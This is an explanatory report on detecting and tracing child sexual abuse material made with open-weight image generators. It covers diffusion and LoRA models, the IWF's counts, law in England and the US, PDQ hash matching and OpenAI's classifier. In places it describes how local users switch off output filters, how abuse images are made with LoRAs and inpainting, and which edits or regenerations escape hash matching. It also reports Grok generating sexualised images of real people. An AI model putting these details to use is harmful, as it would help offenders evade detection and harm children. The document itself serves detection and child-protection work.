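# Detecting and tracing abuse material produced by locally run generative models

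## Locally run models and the material made with them

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images or videos that depict the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child, whether a camera or a computer produced them. Generative AI became a practical source of it in 2022, when image generators could first turn text into convincing photographs. Some generators run only on their makers' servers, but anyone can download the trained parameters (the "weights") of an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where no company sees the prompts or the images. Most people who do this make ordinary pictures. When someone makes CSAM, the finished image is usually the first evidence anyone else sees, so platforms, investigators and the websites that distribute models have to work backwards from it.

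### From noise to image

Nearly all current image generators are diffusion models. Their training needs a very large collection of captioned pictures. The training program takes a picture, mixes in random noise (something like the static on an untuned television), and has a neural network estimate the noise from the spoiled picture and its caption. In symbols,

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon$$

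where $x_0$ is the clean picture, $\varepsilon$ is the noise, and $a_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number $t$ rises, so that the last step is almost pure noise. The program compares the network's estimate with the noise it really added and nudges the weights to shrink the difference.

To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise. The network estimates how much of it is noise given the user's prompt, and the program removes a little, repeating the cycle until a clean picture is left. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, describe how the system splits the prompt into small pieces, matches them to visual concepts from training, and pulls the picture closer to those concepts at each step. Different starting noise gives a different picture, so one model can produce endless new images that no catalogue of known abuse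 images will contain.

A diffusion model can combine concepts that never appeared together in its training pictures, so removing CSAM from the training data is necessary but may not be enough. Ó Ciardha and colleagues point out that a model that has learned ordinary pictures of children and adult sexual imagery separately may still be able to merge the two. Developers have not always removed CSAM from training data. LAION-5B, a widely used collection of five billion captioned images, contained links to CSAM, and early versions of the open-weight model Stable Diffusion were trained on images from that collection.

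A general-purpose model of this kind is called a base model. Training one from scratch is expensive, so people who want something more specific train an existing one further on a smaller set of chosen examples, producing a fine-tune. An ordinary fine-tune is a full copy of the model with altered weights, so the file is very large.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) gets a similar effect to full fine-tuning with a small add-on file. A network's weights are stored in large tables of numbers. LoRA leaves a table $W$ unchanged and learns a correction to add to it, so that the model computes with $W + BA$, where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. If $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, full fine-tuning can change a million numbers. If $B$ has ten columns and $A$ has ten rows, they hold only 20,000 numbers between them. People call the add-on file "a LoRA". It doesn't work without its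 base model, but its owner can share it separately, and it can push a general model towards a drawing style, a setting or one person's face.

Almost all LoRAs are harmless, but some are not. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British hotline that assesses reported abuse imagery and gets it removed, found 202 separate models on a single dark-web forum in December 2025, including some made to reproduce the likenesses of identified abuse victims and of child actors, according to its report *Harm without limits* (2026). Hubs and courts have found such likeness models awkward to deal with, partly because they are neither abuse images nor general-purpose tools.

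### Who can still step in

A model is a set of numbers and instructions for using them. Prompt filters, user accounts and activity logs are separate software, controlled by whoever runs the model. On a hosted service that is a company, but a user who runs the model on a home computer can leave them out.

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares the two big releases of 2022. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 on its own servers, filtered explicit content from the training data, screened prompts and outputs, required registration, suspended suspicious accounts and kept updating the system after release. Researchers later got some sexual content past these controls, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no successful large-scale use of DALL-E 2 to make intimate imagery of specific people. Four months after DALL-E 2's release, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion's weights with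 a licence, a user agreement and an output filter. Users could switch the filter off, and nobody could enforce the terms on users' own computers.

Safeguards built into the weights, such as careful selection of the training data, are harder to remove, though further training can undo them too. They also protect only the model versions that have them.

| Point of control | Hosted service | Model on a home computer |
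|---|---|---|
| Access | The company can require an account and close it | A hub can refuse to host the file or record who takes it |
| Prompt | The company can screen it and keep a log | Only the user sees it |
| Output | The company can scan it before delivery | Only the user sees it until it is shared |
| Later repair | One update reaches every user | Old copies go on working |
| Sharing | Platforms can detect and remove the image | The same |
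| Investigation | Company records and the suspect's device | The device, and whatever it reveals |

Partial evidence can still come from three places: the model hub (a website such as Hugging Face or Civitai that hosts models and LoRAs for download), the platform where an image surfaces, and the device that police seize. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) lists what a hub's operator can observe: download counts, the base model that an uploader declares, and the sample images that users post. Uploaders supply much of this information and can falsify it, and it is lost once a file moves to a private channel. A platform has the image but seldom any information about how it was made. The device may hold the model, the prompts and the outputs together, but investigators need a reason to seize it first.

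Companies that host their models do not always prevent misuse either. In late December 2025, users of xAI's model Grok used its image-editing feature to sexualise photographs of real people. Kamachee and colleagues cite a peak of up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour. A hosting company can at least stop the output at its source, which no one can do once thousands of people have copied the model file.

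### Synthetic children, altered photographs and known victims

"AI-generated" covers material with quite different consequences for the people looking into it.

A wholly synthetic image shows a child who does not exist, in a scene the model generated entirely from noise. Such images are difficult to tell from photographs. An investigator may spend days searching for a child who does not exist, or leave a real child in danger after wrongly dismissing a photograph as synthetic.

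Some abuse material is made by altering a photograph of a real child. Mai and colleagues list the main techniques as face swaps, style transfer and inpainting, in which a model fills in a chosen region of an existing picture. "Nudifying" tools use the same methods to remove or change clothing. The offender may never have met the child. A staff member at Thorn, a child-protection organisation, told Fortune (2026) of abuse material made from innocent pictures like those on a school's sports pages. Sometimes the offender is a classmate. Because much of the picture is authentic, software that looks for fully generated images can miss it. Mixing real and generated content also hides details that investigators would otherwise use to trace the picture's origin.

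British children are reporting more suspected fake sexual images of themselves. Report Remove, a service run by the IWF and the helpline Childline, lets under-18s confidentially report sexual images of themselves. According to ESCB, a British safeguarding site, the service received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. By the end of June, 268 of the reports it had acted on as confirmed CSAM involved suspected faked imagery.

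Offenders make new images of known victims by editing old recordings of real abuse, or by training a LoRA on them and generating scenes that never took place. The Internet Watch Foundation describes the case of a woman it calls Olivia, whom a trusted person abused from the age of three until she was eight. She is now in her twenties. Recordings of the abuse still circulate, and analysts have found freely available LoRAs trained on them. An investigator may therefore find a new image that matches nothing on file, even though the victim is safe and police may have closed the original case long ago.

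These kinds overlap. An image made with a LoRA like the ones in Olivia's case can depict a real person even if it contains no pixels from a photograph. A synthetic image can therefore have a victim, and a detector that only identifies whether an image came from AI does not settle the more urgent question of whether it depicts a real person.

### What the IWF's counts measure

The most widely quoted numbers come from the IWF, which assessed 8,029 AI-generated items as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025 (4,586 images and 3,443 videos). It had recorded 13 such videos in 2024. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports 6,310 images for the first half of 2026, excluding videos, which is already more images than in all of 2025.

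The number of AI images fell by roughly a third in 2025, while the number of videos rose from almost none to thousands. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives 15,036 realistic items for 2024 and 2025 together. Subtracting the 2025 items and the 13 videos from 2024 leaves about 7,000 images for 2024. The 40% rise in images in 2026 is therefore a rise from a low year. That percentage also uses a 2025 total of 4,512 images, slightly below the 4,586 in the IWF's annual data, which would make the rise 38%. Even so, 6,310 images in six months is a much faster pace than in either earlier year.

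These data don't show whether offenders made fewer images in 2025. The Internet Watch Foundation says its totals depend on where analysts search and what the public reports. Its analysts had the impression that people moved from still images to video as new open-weight video models appeared that year, but the hotline does not record this. The 8,029 items came from 491 reports, about 16 per report, so a few large finds can change the annual total substantially. Some creators also produce long sets showing the same child, while 180 of the 2025 images were grids, each containing several pictures but counted as one image.

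Analysts mark an item as AI-generated because of an obvious mistake in the picture, a victim who identifies it as AI, or information from its creator (Euronews, 2026). Obvious mistakes are getting rarer. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) report *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* says that the glossy look that used to give these images away stopped being a reliable sign in 2025, as some now look grainy and badly lit, like ordinary snapshots. Analysts sometimes recognise a fake only because they know the child and know that the scene never happened. Of the 449,298 abuse images of all kinds that the IWF recorded in 2025, 1% were marked as AI-generated. Some of the other 99% may well be AI images that nobody recognised, so the 1% is better treated as a minimum.

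Analysts never see most of this material, because images can stay on the computer that made them or pass between people over encrypted connections. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) cites a report estimating that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, 23,000 of them of children. Many of those would not meet the British legal test for CSAM, and they were made by a hosted service, not on a home computer. But if a single product can produce 23,000 such images in under two weeks, a hotline's annual count of 8,029 must be far below the number produced.

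### How much comes from open-weight models

The evidence for CSAM is testimony. According to the Internet Watch Foundation, open models remain the "tool of choice" for offenders, and its analysts have seen dark-web communities warn members off hosted services for fear of leaving a record. Tangermann (2026), in *A Core Demographic of People Who Love AI*, relays what Rebecca Portnoff, Thorn's head of data science, who co-wrote the paper on harms, told Bloomberg: offenders now use more than 500 open models for CSAM, up from under a dozen two years earlier. Her figure does not measure how many images each model produced.

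The closest thing to a measurement covers material depicting adults. Cui and colleagues collected posts over 41 days in early 2026 from a 4chan board where users request and exchange non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning intimate images of identifiable adults made or shared without their consent. They identified 24,105 AI-generated items. They used a commercial detector to estimate the most likely source model for each fully generated image and each video, taking a majority vote over five frames for videos. Two model families with public weights accounted for 57.7% of the fully generated images, and two others for 73.8% of the videos.

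The decimals in the study's figures should not be given much weight. Cui and colleagues left altered photographs out of the attribution because the detector handles them badly, and they did not test its choice of source model on images of known origin. Identifying the model family also does not show where the model ran, since commercial websites run open-weight models on their own servers too. The data do support the conclusion that open-weight families supplied most of the adult NCII on that board. Applying this result to CSAM requires an assumption, though a reasonable one, given how strongly the offenders whom the IWF watches prefer to avoid hosted services.

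Kamachee and colleagues found a similar concentration when they counted search results for ten open-weight video families on Reddit and Civitai. One family accounted for 40% of the hits in adult Reddit forums and 94% of the adult videos on Civitai. They used adult sexual content in general as a stand-in for abuse, and the percentages compare open-weight models only with one another. If a few developers supply the base models behind most of the misuse, those developers' choices matter a great deal for prevention.

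### Which images are illegal

England and Wales criminalise both realistic and unrealistic images, under separate statutes. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers an "indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph" of a child, and "pseudo-photograph" includes photorealistic AI images, whether or not the child exists. Section 62 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 covers "prohibited images", which include cartoons, drawings and AI images that do not look like photographs, and sets a different threshold for what the image must show. The IWF counts the two categories separately. The 8,029 items of 2025 are all realistic, and it assessed a further 82 as prohibited.

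American federal law depends more on who is depicted. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects purely synthetic imagery unless it is obscene or shows an actual, identifiable child. Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which bans synthetic material that is obscene. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), courts consider material obscene if it meets all three parts of a test: an average person applying community standards would find that it appeals to prurient interest, it is patently offensive, and it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

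American prosecutors have a fairly strong legal basis for cases involving an altered photograph of a recognisable child or a new image of a known victim. If the child is wholly synthetic, the case may depend on obscenity, which Mai and colleagues observe is a judgement about context that cannot be made from the image alone. The law on possession is even less settled. The Internet Watch Foundation notes a recent district court ruling that the constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-generated CSAM, though not its production. American law and the law of England and Wales both treat the tools separately from the images, and England and Wales now has an offence for making or supplying an image generator intended for CSAM.

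### Four measures of a detector

Platforms cannot review every upload by hand, so they rely on software that flags suspicious items. The software's usefulness depends on which errors it makes and how often. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 images, of which 100 are CSAM. A detector flags 90 of those 100, along with 99 of the 9,900 innocent images.

- **Recall** is the share of true cases that the detector flags: 90 out of 100, or 90%.
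- **False positive rate** is the share of innocent items that it wrongly flags: 99 out of 9,900, or 1%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that are true cases: 90 out of 189, or 48%.

A detector with a false positive rate of 1% can be wrong on half the images it flags, and that share grows as the material gets rarer. If only 10 of 10,000 images were CSAM, the same detector would flag 9 of them along with about 100 innocent ones, and its precision would drop to 8%. The proportion of CSAM on real platforms is far lower.

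All three numbers depend on where the operator sets the threshold. A detector normally gives each image a score, and a lower threshold catches more abuse but raises more false alarms. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds as the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent item. If the CSAM image scores higher in 97 of 100 such pairs, the AUROC is about 0.97. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. AUROC does not reflect how rare true cases are, because each pair has one image of each kind. A detector with an excellent AUROC can therefore still produce too many false alarms for reviewers to handle.

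## Matching images against known material

The standard way for a platform to find CSAM is to compare every upload with a list of images that people have already confirmed as abuse. Software calculates a hash, a short string of characters, from each image file and compares the hashes, so nobody has to look at the upload. This method can only find images that are already on the list, and a generative model can keep producing new ones.

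### From a confirmed image to a blocked upload

Before any image's hash goes on the IWF's list, an assessor views the image, grades its severity and records details such as the child's apparent age. According to the IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards*, the grading software then creates the hash automatically, and a separate quality team checks the assessments for accuracy and consistency. Member companies can download the list. When a user uploads a picture, the company's software computes its hash and searches the list for it. If there is a match, the company can block the upload and report it.

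Companies work with hashes because they usually aren't allowed to keep the images. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) sets out who may hold images and hashes, mainly under American law. Hotlines and police can store CSAM, but AI developers generally can't. Developers can get hashes from bodies such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives platforms' reports through its CyberTipline. The IWF's *All-time hash data* reports that its list held 3,224,085 hashes and had 54 subscribing members at the end of 2025.

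### Exact and perceptual hashes

A cryptographic hash identifies one exact file. If someone changes a single pixel, the new hash looks nothing like the old one. Two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical, and searching is very fast. Hotlines distribute MD5, SHA-1 and SHA-256 hashes, which can also identify a re-uploaded model file. They are much less useful for pictures that move between websites, because many sites recompress or resize uploads, and every such copy gets a different hash.

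A perceptual hash describes roughly what a picture looks like. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), by the British communications regulator, gives a simple example. A program shrinks a picture, turns it grey and divides it into a five-by-five grid. It then writes a 1 or a 0 for each square, depending on whether it is brighter or darker than average, and these 25 digits are the hash. Recompressing the picture barely changes which squares are bright, so the copy gets the same hash or nearly the same one.

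Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed PhotoDNA, the best-known perceptual hash for CSAM, in 2009. It divides the picture into squares and measures the edges in each one. Microsoft licenses it only to eligible organisations, so independent researchers have had little chance to test it. PDQ, which Facebook developed and released as open-source software in 2019, is easier to study, and most of the public evidence on errors concerns PDQ or related hashes.

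Software can't compare a PDQ hash with a PhotoDNA hash. Ofcom points out that there is no known way to convert a list of hashes from one type to another, so anyone who maintains a list and wants to switch has to hash the original images again, if they are still available.

### An example with PDQ

PDQ shrinks the image and breaks it down into wave patterns of light and dark, some broad and some fine. It keeps the strengths of 256 of the broader patterns and finds their median. Each strength above the median becomes a 1 and the rest become 0, which gives a hash of 256 bits. The difference between two hashes, called the Hamming distance, is the number of positions where they disagree:

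$$d(h,h') = \sum_{i=1}^{256} |h_i - h'_i|$$

The PDQ specification, as quoted in the pkg.go.dev documentation for one version of the software, recommends treating two images as a match when $d$ is 31 or less. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019) gives the limit as 30. These limits are the same in practice because splitting at the median makes half the bits in each hash 1 and half 0, so two hashes always differ in an even number of places.

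The figures below illustrate how a catalogued photograph's hash compares with the hashes of several other files. The averages for compression, resizing and unrelated pictures come from tests on ordinary Flickr photographs in *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques* (McKeown and Buchanan, 2023). The figure for changing the file format comes from Dalins and colleagues.

| File compared with the catalogued photograph | Typical number of differing bits | Match at 31? |
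|---|---|---|
| Same picture in another file format | 0 | Yes |
| Same picture, heavily compressed | 2 | Yes |
| Same picture, enlarged by half | 6 | Yes |
| Small thumbnail of the picture | 18 | Usually |
| Unrelated picture | 128 | No |

Unrelated pictures differ in about 128 bits because each bit agrees or disagrees more or less by chance, like a coin toss.

If someone uses a model to generate the same scene again, with a child who looks the same, a person would see the connection immediately. PDQ would not normally match the two pictures, because the new one arranges light and dark differently and its hash is likely to differ from the original's by about 128 bits. A similar composition would reduce that difference, but it has to fall by 97 bits to count as a match. Ofcom illustrates this with hamburgers. Two very different pictures of the same hamburger should not match, while two very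 similar pictures of different hamburgers might.

An image made by lightly editing a known photograph, however, keeps most of the original layout. When Dalins and colleagues added a word of text to each picture, most hashes changed by fewer than ten bits. They did not test AI edits, but an AI tool that alters a similarly small area should also leave the match intact. The match shows only that the upload resembles a known picture. If the edit added another child's face, a reviewer who relies on the old record could overlook a second victim.

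### How often matching goes wrong

The best test of recall on real abuse material is still by Dalins and colleagues, who worked with the Australian Federal Police. They took 225,887 images that police had confirmed as CSAM in ten investigations, converted each to a randomly chosen file format and compared the hashes. PDQ matched 99.96% of them. It also worked well after moderate shrinking. Heavier changes sharply reduced recall, and some prevented matches altogether.

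Some of these failures may be repairable. *Beyond Hamming Distance* (McKeown, 2025) shows that counting differing bits ignores their positions in the hash. A comparison that uses those positions can recover matches that the count misses. That would suit existing hash lists, because nobody would need to find and rehash the original images.

Any single pair of unrelated pictures is unlikely to produce a false match. McKeown and Buchanan compared about 50 million pairs of Flickr photographs and found an average distance between hashes of 128 bits, with a standard deviation of 8.2. If the bits were independent coin tosses, the standard deviation would be 8, and the probability of two hashes coming within 31 bits of each other would be below one in $10^{36}$.

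Real pictures are not that random. The closest pair in the 50 million differed in only 10 bits, though these may have been two versions of one photograph, since the researchers had removed only exact duplicates. Unrelated pictures can also have the same layout. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large collection of captioned images, used pHash, an older 64-bit hash, to remove duplicates. The hash grouped a bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug because each was a small object on a plain background. PDQ reduces this risk by scoring each image's quality, and its specification recommends discarding the hashes of images with too little detail.

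The chance of a false match also grows with the size of the list. If an innocent upload has a probability $p$ of falsely matching any one entry, its probability of matching something in a list of $N$ entries is roughly $Np$, as long as $Np$ is small. With the IWF's 3.2 million hashes, even a $p$ of one in 100 million would flag about 3% of innocent uploads. Short hashes cannot reach even that level of accuracy. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) reports that pHash exceeded one false match per 100 million pairs even when only identical hashes counted as matches. PDQ's 256-bit hashes can distinguish more images, but in the same tests some altered copies scored about the same as some unrelated pictures, near the threshold for hashes of this kind. An operator who tightens the threshold to avoid false alarms therefore misses some real matches.

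In the first half of 2025, NCMEC received 485,000 reports with the "Generative AI" box ticked, 380,000 of them from Amazon. Newspapers took the total as evidence of a surge in AI-generated CSAM. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* relays Bloomberg's later finding that Amazon had been scanning the training data for its own models, that all of its reports were hash matches to supposedly known CSAM, and that none concerned AI-generated material. Amazon said it had chosen an "over-inclusive threshold" that produced a high percentage of false positives, but did not say how high.

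Platforms do not routinely publish the false positive rates of their CSAM matching. Laboratory results can't substitute for these figures, because each company chooses its own hash and threshold and decides whether a person checks the matches.

### Lists that include AI images

Once an assessor has confirmed an AI-generated image, its hash is matched in the same way as any other image's. The Internet Watch Foundation puts realistic AI images on the same Hash List as photographs, and cartoons and other non-photographic images on a separate list. Each entry can record that the item is AI-generated. This is increasingly difficult to determine, but matching does not depend on it. If an assessor mistakes an AI image for a photograph, its hash will still match later copies.

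According to OpenAI's developer guide *Build with child safety in mind*, NCMEC offers platforms separate lists for known CSAM, "exploitative" images and AI-generated CSAM. Having a separate list for AI-generated material could help platforms send matches to the right reviewers, since a match to a wholly synthetic image calls for a different response from a match to a recording of real abuse.

Hotlines also pool their hashes. NCMEC hosts a platform that gives companies free access to hashes from its own analysts, the IWF and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (Stella Polaris, *NCMEC Hash Sharing Platform*). Munoz Aroca (2019) reported in *Landmark data sharing agreement to help safeguard victims of sexual abuse imagery* that the platform held more than 3.5 million hashes when the IWF joined in December 2019. Companies still need software to match images against these hashes. The IWF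 offers eligible small firms a service called Image Intercept, which takes little technical skill to install.

Mistakes in a shared list also spread to the services that use it. Ofcom notes that outsiders may be unable to check why an entry is there, because possessing the image would be illegal.

### Images that victims report

Some hash lists are built from submissions by the people depicted. StopNCII, which is for adults, holds hashes of non-consensual intimate images that victims have supplied, so that participating platforms can block copies. NCMEC's Take It Down does similar work for sexual images of people under 18, and British children can use Report Remove. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) reports that Take It Down uses PDQ. It also warns that services should protect victims' hashes almost as carefully as the images, because a hash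 can reveal something about the original image.

In Britain, Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) recommends that certain services detect adult NCII by hash matching with a database at least as good as StopNCII's. The amended codes set a date of 30 September 2026. SWGfL, the charity that runs StopNCII, says the expected measures cover explicit AI deepfakes, and a platform without hash matching must be able to show that its own methods work.

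Hash-matching services work well when people repeatedly share the same image. They help less with generated NCII, because someone must have a copy of the file to hash it. A victim may never see the images that strangers make from her photographs, and blocking one image does not block new ones.

### Does generation defeat hashing?

Hash matching cannot detect an AI-generated image the first time it appears. After that, the image is no harder to match than a photograph. Hashing is therefore more useful the more often people repost the same files.

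Suppose that $D$ different images appear $T$ times in total on platforms that check the list. Even if an assessor confirmed every image the moment it first appeared, matching could catch at most $T-D$ of those appearances, or a share of

$$1-\frac{D}{T}$$

If each image appears ten times, the limit is 90%. If an offender generates 1,000 pictures and posts each one once, it is zero.

Nobody has published a measurement of how often AI-generated CSAM recirculates. The nearest figure is Google's estimate, cited in NCMEC's *Briefly*, that about 90% of the imagery Google reports to the CyberTipline is already known. That estimate covers CSAM of every kind. It also counts only what Google found, which skews it toward known images, because a system that relies on a list of known images mostly finds images on that list. According to the same NCMEC page, platforms do not usually disclose how many images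 each detection method catches, so outsiders cannot work out the AI share.

Adding images to a list of known material mainly takes human attention. In 2025 the IWF's 14 assessors assessed 514,831 images and videos showing child sexual abuse, or about 37,000 each. Of these, 317,101 were new to its list. AI-generated material has not yet overwhelmed this work. Even if all 8,029 realistic AI items that the IWF identified that year were new, they would make up only about 2.5% of the additions, although unrecognised AI images would raise that share.

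One person with a home computer can now produce thousands of new images overnight without recording more abuse or finding more photographs to alter, and each image needs its own assessment before its hash is useful. Assessors will get the most benefit from hashing images that spread. To detect an image that appears only once, a platform needs a classifier, which can score uncatalogued images.

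## Classifiers for images nobody has catalogued

A classifier scores a picture by what it depicts. Kale and colleagues consider content moderation infeasible for open models, so the platform where a locally made image surfaces is usually the one that has to run the classifier. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) says that hotlines and governments also use classifiers to sort reported material, prioritize cases and reduce how much investigators have to view.

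### How a classifier learns

A common design has two parts. A large vision network, already trained on ordinary pictures, converts each image into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Pictures of similar things get similar embeddings, even if their layouts differ. A much smaller network then learns from labelled examples which embeddings go with abuse. In its simplest form it computes

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot v+b)}}$$

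where $v$ is the embedding, $w$ holds a weight for each number in it, $b$ is a constant, and the score $s$ lies between 0 and 1. During training, the program calculates a penalty for every example: $-\ln s$ if the image is abusive and $-\ln(1-s)$ if it is innocent. An abuse image that scores 0.9 adds a penalty of 0.11, while one that scores 0.1 adds 2.3. The program adjusts $w$ and $b$ to make the total as small as possible, so confident mistakes influence it most.

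If someone regenerates a known scene, a perceptual hash like PDQ will not normally match the new image to the original. The embeddings of the two images are likely to be close, though, because the content is nearly the same. Similar content also explains the mistakes that classifiers tend to make, because an innocent picture can have a lot in common with an abusive one.

A developer without access to CSAM can combine a classifier for adult sexual imagery with one for apparent age, since neither needs CSAM for training, and flag images that appear both to be sexual and to show a minor. But each classifier misses some true cases. If each detects 90% of what it should and their errors are independent, the pair detects only 81%. An age classifier that relies on faces is also less reliable when the image doesn't show one. Developers who can get access to confirmed abuse images have much better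 training material.

### Who can use real abuse images

According to Kale and colleagues, the hotlines and police forces that are allowed to store CSAM in the United States can also train classifiers on it, though police might lack the budget or technical skill. Only police are allowed to generate CSAM. AI companies may train on it only in narrow circumstances. In some cases, a company may extract embeddings from CSAM it detects on its own platform and train on those. It can also work with a hotline, which may grant secure access for a limited purpose.

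OpenAI's work with NCMEC let it train and test a classifier on access-controlled data from past cases. Some other classifiers use Britain's Child Abuse Imagery Database, a police collection. Rodriguez and colleagues expect those to perform differently, so one classifier's results are a poor guide to another's.

Labels can also be inconsistent, because a hotline's assessors apply their own country's law. A drawing that counts as a prohibited image in England may be lawful in the United States. If a developer merges collections that follow different definitions, the classifier learns a blend of them. Labelling age is an even more basic problem, because assessors seldom know the true age of an unidentified child, and a wholly synthetic child has none. They therefore record how old the child looks.

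Developers set aside part of the labelled collection for testing. Abuse images often come in series, and if one picture from a series goes into training and a near-copy goes into the test, the classifier can score well by recognising the series. Developers therefore need to remove such duplicates. OpenAI (2026) covers this step, among others, in the model card for its classifier. A model card describes how a model's developers built and tested it and where it performs badly.

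### Finding 100 images among 10 million

Suppose a platform receives 10 million uploads, 100 of which are CSAM, and its classifier has a recall of 85%. The classifier flags 85 of the 100. The number of false alarms depends on the false positive rate. The table assumes that a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each flagged image.

| False positive rate | False flags | True flags | Precision | Review time |
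|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 10,000 | 85 | 0.8% | 84 hours |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | 85 | 8% | 9 hours |
| 0.001% | about 100 | 85 | 46% | 1.5 hours |

The classifier in the top row would look excellent in a laboratory. On a test set with equal numbers of abusive and innocent images, its precision would be 99.9%. It drops below 1% on the platform because innocent uploads outnumber abusive ones by about 100,000 to one:

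$$\frac{\text{true flags}}{\text{false flags}}=\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{false positive rate}}\times\frac{\text{abusive uploads}}{\text{innocent uploads}}$$

If a classifier has a recall of 0.85 and a false positive rate of 0.001, the ratio of the two is 850. Multiplying that ratio by a prevalence of one in 100,000 gives 0.0085, or about one true flag for every 118 false ones.

An operator can easily misread the scores for the same reason. If developers trained a classifier on equal numbers of abuse and non-abuse images, a score of 0.99 might well mean a 99% chance of abuse within that collection. An upload to this platform with the same score would have about a 0.1% chance of being CSAM. The score is still useful for ranking images, but the operator has to choose the threshold by reviewing a sample of the platform's own traffic.

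The three rows describe different classifiers, but an operator with only one can still raise its threshold. Suppose this cuts the false flags from 10,000 to 100 and reduces recall from 85% to 60%. Reviewers would then receive 160 images instead of 10,085, and the platform would miss 40 abuse images instead of 15. A large review team might reasonably prefer the lower threshold, but a small one might never finish the queue, leaving many of the extra true flags unreviewed.

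People have to make the final decision at either threshold. OpenAI's developer guide recommends that people review high-confidence or high-severity flags, and that these reviewers be trained to understand the limits of the automated system. A platform may also want to check a few images from just below the threshold occasionally, since its staff would otherwise never see what the classifier misses.

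Very low false positive rates are hard to verify. A tester would have to run about 300,000 innocent images through a classifier with no false positives to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.001%. Even then, the result would apply only to similar images, so a test on landscapes would be little help to a service that stores family albums.

### Thorn, Google and OpenAI

Platforms have relied on what Rodriguez and colleagues call "fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers". One is Safer Predict, which its maker, Thorn, describes as a tool for detecting suspected new CSAM in images and videos, whether they come from an AI company's training data, user uploads or model output. A companion classifier covers text.

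Google's Content Safety API also takes images and videos. It gives each file a review priority, which is higher when the file is more likely to contain CSAM. Reviewers can use the priorities to decide what to open first. A manager deciding how many reviewers to hire also needs to know how many high-priority files will turn out to be innocent, and the priorities don't show this.

Neither organisation has published a model card for its classifier. OpenAI's card is the first for any CSAM classifier, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST makes free safety software, and OpenAI connected its classifier to ROOST's review tool, Coop, at launch, so ROOST has an interest in the classifier's success. Camille François, one of Rodriguez's co-authors, works at ROOST.

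OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced the classifier on 16 November 2026. Organisations can use it for free if OpenAI approves their application. As with other free tools for finding new CSAM, they must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST explains that many small developers have had neither the money for a classifier nor the systems to act on its results. A few companies account for the overwhelming majority of reports to hotlines, while thousands of registered providers report too little or nothing. If free tools lead these providers to report more, the total number of reports will rise even if offenders produce no more material.

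OpenAI's classifier also gives a separate signal for whether suspected CSAM may be AI-generated. OpenAI describes it as the first broadly available classifier to do so, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). The signal can help platform staff decide what to review first. Safer by Thorn's *What is AI-Generated CSAM?* (2026) explains that new abuse images usually get a lot of attention because they may show an unidentified child, and that a growing volume of AI-generated images makes those cases harder to pick out quickly.

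### What OpenAI's tests found

OpenAI tested the classifier offline, on stored images with known labels, and online, on images people uploaded to a live service. Only the offline tests can measure recall properly, because the testers know in advance which images are abusive.

Most worryingly, the main signal flagged 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because even with only 100 images in each group, it would produce a gap this wide less than once in a thousand tests. That calculation treats the images as independent, however, so the evidence would be weaker if most of the images showed the same few children.

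Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that abuse of Black children could be more likely to go undetected if the test set resembles real cases. They also note that American racial categories do not measure physical appearance, which makes the cause harder to find. Researchers have documented similar disparities in text moderation and image filtering, so other CSAM classifiers may well have the same problem. Outsiders cannot check because the other developers have not published comparable results.

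Lowering the threshold would catch more of the missed images, but it would be a poor fix because it would also raise false alarms across the whole service. Lowering it only for images of Black children would require another classifier to guess race, and that classifier would make its own errors. If the training data contain too few suitable examples, adding some is more promising, but OpenAI depends on outside organisations for that data.

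In the online test, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Newsroom America's report that the flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse is the same finding expressed another way. If the old tool flags 1,000 images and the new one flags 520, and both find the same number of true cases, precision rises by a factor of 1,000/520, or about 1.9.

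This would save reviewers a great deal of work, but the result is only a ratio of the new tool's precision to the old tool's. Precision might have risen from 5% to 10%, or from 50% to 96%. Since the new precision can't exceed 100%, at most about 52% of the old tool's flags were correct. The comparison also leaves recall unknown, because it doesn't count the abuse images that both tools missed.

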